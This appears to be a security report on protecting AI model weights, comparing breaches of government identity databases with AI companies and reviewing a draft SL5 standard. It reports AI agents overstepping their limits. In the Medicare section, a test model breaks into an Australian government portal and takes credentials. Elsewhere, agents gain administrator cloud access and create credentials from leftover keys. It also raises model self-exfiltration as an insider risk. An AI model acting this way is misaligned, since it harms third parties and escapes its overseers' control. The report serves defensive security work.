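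Hosting companies can be even more dangerous suppliers. But in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the only customer assets accessed were solutions to security tests in five datasets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The damage a supplier's breach can do depends on what the supplier needs for its work. A contractor who grades a model's answers needs only the answers, and most testers can work through an interface. But a cloud company keeps the machines that store the weights in its own buildings, where its technicians may be able to open those machines. An AI company can therefore keep weights away from most of its suppliers by giving them only an interface, but it needs some other protection against its cloud company.

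### Thousands of entrances or a few

Many offices have to consult an identity database, so its owner can make the access points safer but cannot close most of them. In the Philippines, every election field office kept its own copy of the national voter list. Less than a year after the website breach, the National Privacy Commission began investigating a second breach of the same list, "under different circumstances" (*NPC starts probe into COMELEC's 2nd large scale data breach*).

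Model weights need far fewer access points than identity databases, so an AI company can store them where a stolen office password, a faulty forum or a contractor's account would not give an attacker access. The draft SL5 standard would do this by cutting the network off from the outside world and allowing only approved programs to run alongside the weights.

### The air gap

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Thiergart and colleagues would put the development, training and internal use of protected models on such a network. It could span several buildings, even in different cities, but each would have to meet the same physical standards. Each link between buildings would have two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

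An air gap would block remote logins like those the intruders used against OPM and FICOBA, because a correct password is useless to someone who cannot reach the login page. It would also prevent the network from serving customers online. That would defeat the purpose of a register, and even temporarily closing outside access to FICOBA was disruptive. A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research could accept this restriction more easily.

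The isolated network would still need new material from outside, such as training data and software. The draft requires incoming data to wait in a physically separate area while automated tools scan for content designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models. People would review whatever the tools flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing tool can reliably detect such content made by a skilled adversary, so an attacker might still get harmful content into the network.

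### Only approved code

Most computers run any program unless something identifies it as harmful. A machine inside a weight enclave would instead run only programs that the company had approved. Staff would test each program and then sign it, using a secret key to produce a code that matches that exact program. The machine would check the code before running the program. If an intruder changed a single character of the program, the code would no longer match.

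The rule that servers run only signed programs applies to what an intruder does after he gets in. Under this rule, OPM's servers should have refused to start the second intruder's malware, even though nobody had yet identified it as malicious. The intruder would then have had to find a flaw in an approved program, steal the signing key or persuade the reviewers to approve his code.

The rule would slow some research considerably. People who study a model's internal mechanisms often work interactively, typing a few lines, looking at the result and trying something else. The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so every change would need testing and a signature. If that approval took one working day, a researcher who now tries 20 variations in an afternoon, each based on the result of the last, would need about a month.

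To limit the burden of code review, Thiergart and colleagues would allow unreviewed code on the rest of the isolated network, outside the enclaves. AI models could write and run experiments there, on confined machines with few privileges. This would suit much of the work of automating AI research, but not experiments that need to read the protected weights.

Training could also suffer, because each enclave would have to fit in a single facility and any transfer above its egress limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. A company that trains one model across several data centres normally has them exchange updates over a network, far more often than a courier could carry disks between them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible. They list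 the problem as an open question and ask for evidence that could change the requirement.

### Zero-days, altered hardware and physical entry

If an AI company's staff already use hardware keys and its web pages pass their security tests, a state-level attacker would turn to zero-days, tampered equipment or burglary. We can learn very little about those methods from the French, Bulgarian and Philippine breaches.

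Public cases probably understate how often states use advanced methods, because victims can report only what they detect. RAND had this problem when it compiled its list of ways to steal model weights. For a few advanced methods used by some states, it found no public evidence and relied on several experts who said that real cases existed.

The break-in at OpenAI is a reason to check that basic security is in place. Three people got in through a forum and a weak login system, even though OpenAI had far more money for security than Comelec did. States use simple methods too, if US officials were right to blame China for the theft at OPM. A company that closes the easy routes makes a state spend more and take greater risks, but the government breaches don't show that the state will then give up.

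Isolation also helps against zero-days. To use one, an attacker must get data to the faulty program, and an air gap removes the easiest way to deliver it. Running fewer programs leaves fewer flaws to find. Neither measure stops every attack, since an approved program can contain a zero-day and a disk or software update can carry an attack across the gap.

Tampered hardware is harder to deal with, because the attacker may have altered the machine before it arrives. The draft standard calls for physical inspection and tests for counterfeit parts. It also calls for AI chips that keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer, such as a dishonest host, cannot read them. Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected part of the computer's main processor to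 isolate their memory, and makers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would release. Chip makers need years to add such features, so AI companies would have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

The draft's defences against physical entry draw on US rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The rooms would have no windows unless safety codes required them, and shielding would stop radio signals from escaping. Visitors would pass through two interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind an authorised person. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance, including a supplier's technician, would need an escort.

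## People with authorised access who copied or sold data

Locked rooms and air gaps keep outsiders away from data, but insiders already have access to it. An employee may copy a whole database, a clerk may sell individual lookups, a foreign intelligence service may recruit a member of staff, or a senior official may give a favoured group far more access than the rules allow. No single defence covers all these cases. A block on bulk copying can stop the employee but not the clerk, who opens one record at a time, and it doesn't help if the senior official can switch it off.

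### A copy taken home

In 2006 a contract worker at Israel's welfare ministry downloaded the national population register to his home computer, according to Hunton's *Israeli Justice Ministry Announces Breakthrough in Information Theft Case*. The indictment alleged that he also copied the monthly updates to the register that the Interior Ministry sent the welfare ministry.

The Jerusalem Post's *Justice Ministry cracks case of massive information theft* describes what investigators believed happened next. The worker, whose job included safeguarding the database, gave a copy to a friend, who passed it to a former classmate. The classmate sold it to a businessman for a few thousand shekels. The businessman gave it to a programmer, who used it to build a search program called Agron 2006. A computer technician then put the data on the internet. The Jerusalem Post reported that the indictment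 differs on one point, alleging that the worker himself sold the data.

The register covered about nine million people, including children and the dead. A police investigation in 2008 identified nobody, and the data protection authority started its own undercover inquiry in 2009, according to Information Age's *Israel’s data watchdog cracks population data theft case*. The authority announced in October 2011 that it had solved the case, and six people had been arrested (Glickman, in *Agron 2006 Population Registry data theft exposed*). By then any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded the register without recruiting anyone.

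Model weights have leaked in much the same way. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted a link to a full copy on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These models are now far behind the frontier.

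In all three cases, one organisation had given another a complete, usable copy of the data, and someone with access to that copy leaked it. The welfare ministry may have needed its own copy of the register to do its work, but most customers of an AI company can use its model through an interface, without a copy of the weights.

### Lookups for sale

In January 2018 *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, reported that one of its journalists had paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees, about $8, for a login to Aadhaar data. She could enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph and telephone number. The authority that runs Aadhaar denied a breach, saying that fingerprints and iris scans were safe and that someone had apparently misused a search tool meant for helping people with complaints. Both accounts can be right, since the tool may have worked as designed but been used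 by someone without authorisation.

Selling access to records can also add up to a very large theft. In Pakistan, investigators reported in 2024 that 2.7 million people's records had leaked from the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) between 2019 and 2023, and they implicated several of its local offices. At a steady pace over five years, that would be almost 1,500 records a day, which could look like ordinary work if it were spread across many clerks.

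The operator of an identity database can limit how many records each clerk opens, require a reason for each search and check a random sample of those reasons. Model weights have no close equivalent to looking up a single record, because a few weights are useless to a buyer. But an AI company's employee could sell access to an unreleased model, and the buyer could then question it and perhaps train another model on its answers. To detect this, the company would need to monitor how staff use its models as well as who accesses the weight files.

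### Access granted from above

In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. His order told agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems, as GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) reports. At the Social Security Administration, the DOGE team wanted Numident, a database of the Social Security numbers, birth details and parents' names of almost every living American.

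In August 2025 Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged that the team had made a live copy of Numident in a cloud environment that it ran itself, with no independent record of who used the data. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) cites internal emails and forms to show how the request passed through the agency:

| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to the disclosure |
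|---|---|
| 6 June | The Supreme Court suspends a lower court's order restricting the team's access |
| 10–11 June | A DOGE-aligned employee asks for cloud space for Numident; the request grows to full administrative control |
| 12 June | A career official rates the plan as high-risk and recommends using no real data |
| 24 June | Staff confirm that the team has administrative control |
| 25 June | Michael Russo, another DOGE-aligned official, approves copying the real data |
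| 15 July | Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer, authorises the system and accepts "all risks" |

In their assessment, the career staff called the potential impact of unauthorised access "catastrophic". Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, says that they put the likelihood of a breach that serious at 35 to 65 per cent. He gives no time period for that estimate, so it is hard to interpret. Agency policy allowed the chief information officer to accept a risk this large, but Moghaddassi had come to the agency as a DOGE engineer, so the approval was not an independent check on the team's request.

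The agency rejected the allegation. Bisignano (2025), the Social Security commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the data was on a secured, continuously monitored server in the agency's cloud, where it had historically been kept. He said the agency had followed its standard process, that access to personal data normally required approval from at least three people, and that nobody had accessed or shared Numident without authorisation.

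Some of this disagreement is about wording. Borges also said the copy was in the agency's Amazon cloud, but he objected to who controlled it there. He cited an employee who confirmed that Moghaddassi's two cloud accounts were "self-administered" and outside the control of the division that normally managed such systems. Bisignano did not say in his letter who administered them. Neither Borges nor Bisignano gave evidence that an outsider reached the copy.

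### What the agency later admitted

In January 2026 government lawyers corrected earlier statements to a federal court about the DOGE team. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions suing the agency, sent the correction to the appeals court. It described several events in March 2025:

- For ten days, team members shared data through links on Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for its data. The agency learned of this only during its later review, and could not establish what they had shared or whether it was still there.
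- A team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in a senior DOGE adviser. The agency believed that it held about 1,000 people's names and addresses, but could not open it to check.
- Another member searched Numident on 24 March, four days after the court had restricted the team's access.
- A member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that the group received its data.

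American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), a newsletter from a campaign group suing for more records, says this filing "seemingly confirmed" Borges's allegations. That overstates the filing, which does not mention the cloud copy. But the filing does cast doubt on the agency's general assurances. Days earlier, the agency had told two senators that its systems and data were secure, according to FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026).

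Another complaint would be much more serious if true, but it remains unproven. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer told colleagues he had two restricted databases, at least one on a thumb drive. The engineer had worked at the Social Security Administration before joining a government contractor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the whistleblower alleged that he wanted to share the data with the contractor. The agency says that it, the engineer and the company have all denied the claims (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*). The agency's Office of the Inspector General told Congress in March 2026 that it was reviewing the complaint.

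Poor records make such allegations hard to settle. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined DOGE's access at six other agencies. Four reported giving their teams access to more than 23 systems but supplied too little information for GAO to determine the extent of that access. The other two did not answer its questions about access. In an earlier audit of the National Labor Relations Board, where the DOGE team had requested access to personnel systems, GAO found no evidence that anyone had used that access during the period it examined.

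Even a complete log is of little use if it does not identify people. According to Borges's disclosure, some of the team's access profiles identified the machine rather than the person using it. At OPM, a whistleblower alleged that a DOGE employee sent software packages, possibly containing passwords, to unknown servers in June 2025. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) say that the account responsible appeared only as "anonymous". Their staff were still asking whether any of the servers belonged to the government, so the packages may not have left its control.

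An AI company's executives can also order exceptions to the rules, for example when a deadline is close or an important researcher complains. Its security staff may be no more able to refuse than the career officials at Social Security were. The company can reduce the risk by requiring approval from someone who does not report to the person asking, and by keeping the logs where neither person can change them.

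### Employees working for another country

None of the identity database cases above involves a proven foreign recruit. Foreign intelligence services try to hide the people they recruit, so public cases probably understate how often such recruitment happens.

The best-known case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. US prosecutors said he began copying files about Google's AI chips and data centre software in 2022, while developing business ties in China. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case shows that an employee can get around monitoring by changing the form of what he copies. However, Ding took designs and technical documents rather than weights, and the case centred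 on his own business plans, so it does not show how a recruited spy would behave.

AI companies expect foreign governments to try recruitment as well. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that state-backed actors could pressure existing staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Background checks may expose a false applicant, but they are less likely to help when someone starts threatening an honest employee years after they were hired.

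Anthropic and OpenAI have hired from US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's recruits include people in "internal risk" roles who watch its own staff. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The companies appear to take spying seriously, but nobody has published evidence of how well these measures work.

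### How the number of users changes the odds

An owner can reduce the risk from insiders by giving fewer people access, even without knowing who is dishonest. Suppose each person with access independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of copying the data in any year. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the true rate.

The chance that one person does not copy the data is 0.9999. For *N* people, the chance that none of them copies it is 0.9999^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9999^*N*.

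| People with access | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The operator of a national register with 10,000 users should therefore expect thefts even if almost all of the users are honest. An AI company can get much closer to the bottom row, since most of its staff can do their work without copying the weights. But it has to count everyone who could copy them, including administrators who can change the access rules and technicians who maintain the storage. If it counts only the researchers on an approved list, it may think it has 50 users when it has several hundred.

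### Two-party authorisation

If copying the weights requires two people's approval, one dishonest employee cannot do it alone. On the same assumptions, the chance that both members of a particular pair turn dishonest in the same year is 1 in 100 million. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs, so the chance that this happens to at least one pair is about 1 in 82,000, compared with 1 in 200 when any one of the fifty could act alone. This somewhat overstates the risk, because the two would also have to find each other and agree to a plan.

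The calculation depends on the two people acting independently, and a state can make sure that they don't. It can study all fifty, perhaps using stolen clearance files, and approach the two who look easiest to bribe or threaten. If it has a 1 in 5 chance of succeeding with each, it has a 1 in 25 chance of getting both. With the same rule and the same number of staff, that is more than 3,000 times the risk in the calculation above.

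An attacker may not need to recruit both the employee who makes a request and the colleague who approves it. A recruited employee could give the colleague a plausible reason to approve the request, or steal the colleague's credentials. People who approve dozens of routine requests a day may also stop reading them.

The draft SL5 standard is meant to make the two-person rule harder to evade. Thiergart and colleagues would apply the rule especially to operations on protected models and the encryption keys that guard them, and would require at least one of the two people to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group. They propose enforcing it technically, for instance by splitting a secret key so that neither person can use it alone. An executive could not then waive the rule just by email. The US security catalogue that the draft builds on also suggests rotating the people who approve requests,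 which makes it harder for a thief to arrange in advance who the second person will be.

The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences to later versions. A company that uses AI agents to approve requests should be careful about counting two copies of the same model as two parties, because they are likely to share the same flaws and a message that fools one may well fool the other.

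### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to protected models and critical systems. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 is for the few custodians of the weights. The company would review the assignments every year.

| Level | Main additional obligations | Checks and monitoring |
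|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement; agreement to be monitored | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring than at levels 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Agreement to two-party authorisation; notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and referees |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work with the most restricted systems |

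Everyone would fill in the draft's "Private SF-86", named after the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if someone moved to a more sensitive job or monitoring raised a concern. Repeated checks give it some chance of noticing debts or unexplained wealth that appeared after it hired the person.

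A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, because it can use only sources it can lawfully access. It may never learn that an intelligence agency already suspects an applicant. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new laws.

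Government help would probably improve vetting, but labs would still need the other controls. A clearance reflects what investigators knew when they granted it, and it can't prevent someone from threatening the employee later. The Social Security case also shows that a government may relax its own rules for people it favours. Vetting therefore better justifies letting someone give one of two required approvals than letting them act alone.

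### Cost, privacy and nationality

Vetting on this scale would be expensive, because the company would have to pay for investigators, staff monitoring, and legal advice wherever it has offices. New employees might wait months for full access, and some good researchers would choose a competitor that asked fewer questions. Limiting the number of custodians would also reduce the expense, since interviewing 50 people thoroughly costs far less than interviewing 5,000. The restrictions on employees after they leave might also be hard to enforce. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, does not uphold most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

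Collecting disclosure forms creates a security risk as well as a privacy one. Each completed form records an employee's past and the pressures on him, and a collection of them would resemble the clearance files stolen from OPM. A foreign intelligence service that copied the forms could work out which custodian to approach. The company should therefore protect them almost as carefully as the weights, and destroy what it no longer needs. Continuous monitoring has drawbacks too. The US catalogue recommends checking personnel records for warning signs, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, but cautions that this could raise serious privacy concerns. Staff may also stop complaining about their managers if they know that a complaint may count as a warning sign.

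Nationality is the hardest of these issues. Some governments threaten relatives who live within their reach, so an employee's family ties abroad can matter to security. But citizenship is a crude guide to those ties, because a naturalised citizen may have parents in the country concerned and a foreign colleague may have no family there. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and in many cases by citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. A classified contract could therefore change whom a company may hire for these jobs, as well as what it can find out about candidates.

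The draft's requirement to report foreign contacts is fairer than a ban on certain nationalities because it applies to everyone at the relevant levels. It would still burden immigrants most, since they have more foreign contacts to report. A company could reduce this unfairness by assessing the specific pressure on each person and offering help to employees whose families are threatened. Employees who expect to lose their jobs for reporting a threat have a strong reason to hide it.

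## How long intrusions went unnoticed

An intruder who stays unnoticed for months has time to find the valuable files, copy them and try again if the first attempt fails. The second intruder at OPM went unnoticed for 343 days. This dwell time ends when the owner discovers the intruder. A disclosure delay follows, during which the owner knows about the theft but the people affected do not. A long dwell time usually means that monitoring failed, but better monitoring would not shorten the disclosure delay, because that comes from a decision to wait.

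Published dwell times probably understate how long intrusions go unnoticed. They exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered, and when logs are missing, they are counted from the earliest entry date that investigators can prove, which may be later than the actual one.

| Case | Entry | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, second intruder | 7 May 2014 | 15 April 2015 (343 days later) | June 2015 (about 7 weeks after discovery) | OPM's security team |
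| Equifax | May 2017 | 29 July 2017 (about 11 weeks) | 7 September 2017 (40 days) | Equifax's staff |
| UK Electoral Commission | 24 August 2021 | October 2022 (about 14 months) | August 2023 (about 10 months) | The Commission |
| South Korea's Onnara system | Around 2022 | Mid-July 2025 (about 3 years) | October 2025 (about 3 months) | The National Intelligence Service |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 (54 days) | 24 September 2026 (43 days) | OpenAI, whose model was the intruder |

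### The UK Electoral Commission

The Electoral Commission oversees elections in the United Kingdom and holds copies of the electoral registers, with the names and home addresses of about 40 million people. On 24 August 2021, an intruder got into its email server through three flaws, together called ProxyShell, that were still unpatched although Microsoft had released fixes in April and May. The intruder left web shells, which are small programs that let an outsider send the server commands over the web. According to *The Electoral Commission reprimand*, issued by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, one of these web shells was still in use in August 2022.

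The Commission had an early chance to find the intruder. On 28 October 2021, 65 days after the intruder got in, an employee reported that the server was sending spam. Staff found malware on it, shut it down, cleaned it and restarted it, and a new scan found nothing. The Commission also told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, which strongly recommended that an accredited firm investigate the rest of its systems. The Commission decided the incident was isolated and, because it was about to move to the cloud, did little more to the old servers.

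The first intruder's web shell remained after the cleanup. Like OPM during the "Big Bang", the Commission had removed the intrusion it could see and taken the lack of further visible activity as evidence that no one else was there. Investigators later identified three clusters of hostile activity. In one, an attacker who had broken in on 3 October 2021 was active again the following March, and investigators could not tell whether the attacker had kept access or broken in again.

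The Commission did not notice the suspicious pattern of login requests until October 2022. It told the public in August 2023, explaining that it had first needed to remove the intruders, assess the damage and improve its security. By then, two years had passed since the breach began, according to UKAuthority's *ICO reprimands Electoral Commission for cyber security shortcomings*.

The regulator reprimanded the Commission for failing to install security fixes and for managing passwords poorly. One of the compromised accounts still had its original password. In an audit, testers quickly cracked the passwords of 178 active accounts because these were identical or similar to the ones the service desk had issued. Both failings help to explain how attackers could get in but not why they stayed for 14 months, which probably had more to do with the decision to ignore the NCSC's advice.

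In March 2024 the NCSC attributed the breach to a Chinese state-backed group, according to Beyond Identity's *UK govt links 2021 Electoral Commission breach to Exchange Server*. The regulator's reprimand does not name any of the intruders, so it is unclear which of the three clusters the attribution covers.

### South Korea's Onnara system

South Korean civil servants prepare and approve official documents in an online system called Onnara. Intruders had access to it for about three years, according to the October 2025 newspaper editorial *E-government holes*. They obtained about 650 of the digital certificates that officials use to prove their identity, and the passwords of 12 users. Onnara is not an identity database, but anyone with a working certificate and its password could impersonate the official it belonged to.

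The intruders came in through the government's remote-work network, the interior ministry said in Lokmat Times' *South Korea tightens security measures after detecting signs of hacking*. Officials use that network to log in from outside, so a connection from an outside computer was not suspicious in itself. In mid-July 2025 the National Intelligence Service found signs of the intrusion, and the ministry began requiring extra authentication from remote workers.

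The public first heard about the breach from the magazine *Phrack*. On 8 August 2025 it reported that a hacker had broken into an attacker's computer and found Onnara access logs, officials' certificate files and source code, according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry did not comment until October. Before then, newspapers could describe the breach only as an allegation, as *State agencies plagued by hacking attacks* did in September.

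The attacker's identity remains unsettled. The *Phrack* report blamed Kimsuky, a North Korean group, with possible Chinese involvement, while The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government But Was It Really North Korea* (2025) discusses the case for China. The government had also blamed North Koreans for a 2024 hack of the contractor that developed and ran Onnara. It began investigating that hack in February 2025, five months before it found the intruders in Onnara itself, but it is unclear whether the two attacks were connected.

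### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax is an American credit reporting company, not a government agency, but its files on about 147 million people held much the same information as a government identity database, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. In May 2017 intruders got in through a known flaw in the software behind a web page where consumers could dispute errors in their files. They ran thousands of searches on the company's databases over the next eleven weeks.

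Equifax had a device that decrypted traffic on its network and checked it for signs of attack, but the device needed a valid digital certificate to do this. The certificate for the breached part of the network had expired many months earlier, so the device let traffic there through without inspecting it. When staff installed a new certificate on 29 July, they saw suspicious traffic almost immediately.

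A device "fails open" if traffic continues when the device stops working, and "fails closed" if traffic stops too. Companies often choose to fail open for public websites because they lose customers when service is interrupted. The connections out of a weight enclave should fail closed. The company would then notice an expired certificate within minutes, because its own transfers would stop.

### The AI agent in the Medicare portal

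In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model couldn't find the answer in published statistics, it turned early on 19 June to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

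The model found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a test file. The portal reports totals rather than individual cases, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI noticed this only when it began reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government presented to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff read the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine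 days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not notice it for the first 54 days. It then knew for 29 days without telling the agency. The government took the last 14 days to read the email, check it and go public. The security researcher Ax Sharma, cited in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), drew attention to the slow detection on both sides.

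OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The account it emailed on 10 September was still incomplete. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An earlier warning, even with less detail, would have given Services Australia a reason to replace its credentials in August.

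OpenAI has acknowledged that the model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, which is more than reading a public page, though some security researchers doubt that the incident was a hack. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, published three days before that acknowledgement, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to an entrance that needed no login. That may explain how the model reached the server.

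Nobody noticed the intrusion for 54 days, but the agent seems to have stayed only briefly. A thief who already knows where a company keeps its model weights might also need only a brief visit, in which case the company would be looking for traces of someone who had left.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it. It has also cut these research environments off from the live internet. Disclosure may be slower to improve. OpenAI has said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, and it had kept quiet for weeks about another incident, in Germany. A company that lost its weights would also have commercial reasons to delay, and most breach-reporting laws concern personal data.

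### Why monitoring failed

Einstein, the US government's intrusion detection system, inspects traffic between federal agencies and the internet. At the time of the OPM thefts it relied mainly on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as the address of a server that earlier intruders used or a sequence of characters from their malware. Einstein raises an alarm when traffic matches a signature.

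Nobody can write a signature for an attack until someone has found and studied it, so Einstein could find the second OPM intruder's traces only after OPM's engineers had supplied the details. An attacker can also avoid a match by changing the program slightly or registering a new domain for a few dollars. Signatures are good for finding where else a known intruder has been, but they are unlikely to catch a state-level attacker who has written new malware for one AI company.

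A detection system also has to be able to read encrypted traffic. OPM installed its decryption tool seven months after the second intruder logged in, and no one at Equifax noticed that its tool had stopped working.

Security staff can monitor only the machines they know about. In 2014 OPM's inspector general reported that the agency had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw that the intruders later used, but the scan missed the page they came in through. An AI company may have more trouble keeping an inventory than either organization, because its researchers and AI agents constantly create and discard machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents under test that gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In another test run that day, a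 model created a new administrator credential using key material that earlier agents had left behind and that a list of machines would not have included.

Missing logs make a long intrusion harder to reconstruct, as OPM found. Logs can be missing because nobody turned logging on or because the intruder deleted them. The criminal group ShinyHunters claims to delete evidence from the machines it breaks into. *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a security researcher who advises sending logs to a different machine as they are written. An AI company should do the same with its records of who opened the weight files, and keep them for years, since the intruders in Onnara went unnoticed for three years.

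Much of the remaining monitoring fails when an intruder uses a valid account. The second OPM intruder used a contractor's password and the Onnara intruders used officials' certificates, so each login passed the checks. To catch such an intruder, a defender has to notice the account doing things its owner normally wouldn't, such as connecting at an unusual hour or opening files unrelated to the owner's job. AI companies have all of these problems on their ordinary office networks, since the problems don't depend on what the stolen files contain.

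### Thieves who announce themselves

Some owners learn of a theft from the thief. In Bulgaria somebody sent the tax agency's databases to the press, and the hackers who broke into the Philippine election commission's website boasted about it. In September 2026 ShinyHunters announced that it had data on every FBI employee and applicant. It defaced the FBI's jobs website and gave the news outlet 404 Media a sample covering 5,000 employees. Muncaster reports that the group wanted the FBI to withdraw or change a public warning about its methods. *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the group said it had used a zero-day, but the FBI blamed a contractor for failing to install a patch.

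Criminals have to reveal a theft to make money or gain attention from it, but a government that wants information usually gains more by keeping the theft secret. Officials attributed the thefts at OPM, Equifax and the Electoral Commission to China. In all three cases, the owner found out because its staff noticed something odd on the network, not because the data had gone on sale.

A state that stole model weights would have even more reason to keep quiet, because it would probably want the next model too, and the company would tighten its security if it discovered the theft. Copying the weights would also leave the original files in place and the model working as before, so neither would alert the company.

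### What could reveal a silent theft of weights

If a stolen model appears in public, its owner may be able to identify it. Researchers have developed ways to mark a model so that it gives a distinctive answer to a secret question, which the owner could put to a rival's product. This would work against a thief who sold access to the model, but not against an intelligence service that ran it on a private network for its own analysts. Without such a mark, similar behaviour is weak evidence of theft, because a rival may have produced it by distillation. A competitor's sudden progress is even weaker evidence, since its own research could explain it.

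A more promising method is to plant decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights or a password that appears to unlock them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so the company should investigate any attempt, whether by an outsider or an employee, even if it matches no known attack signature. A careful insider may know about the decoys and avoid them, so the company should tell very few people which they are.

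The owner may also learn of a theft from someone with access to the thief's computer. The Onnara files turned up on the attacker's computer, where the defenders could not have looked. Intelligence agencies break into such computers as part of their work, so they may learn of a theft of weights before the company does. They may hesitate to warn the company, because the thief could realize from its reaction that someone is watching him. AI companies could make a warning more likely by having staff cleared to receive secret information and a contact whom an agency can reach at any hour. OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows that an inbox for public tip-offs is a poor way to receive such warnings.

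### Odd transfers in a quiet network

The best place to detect weight theft is probably the edge of the enclave that holds the weights, because so little should cross it. Suppose an alarm wrongly flags one in every 1,000 legitimate events. A national register with a million searches a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21 full-time staff, who would soon be tempted to dismiss alarms without reading them. An enclave with 200 outgoing transfers a day would produce one false alarm every five days. These figures are invented, but traffic at a large register and a small enclave could easily differ by this much.

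The company could use the spare time to make the alarm more sensitive. If it flagged one in 20 legitimate transfers, the enclave would have only ten false alarms a day, and staff could ask whoever made each flagged transfer what it was for. The register's owner could not do this for 50,000 searches.

AI may help detect intrusions sooner by reviewing alarms that people have no time to check. Hugging Face told Scientific American that its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the July 2026 breach. However, that intruder was an AI agent that carried out many thousands of actions, and a patient spy would leave far fewer traces.

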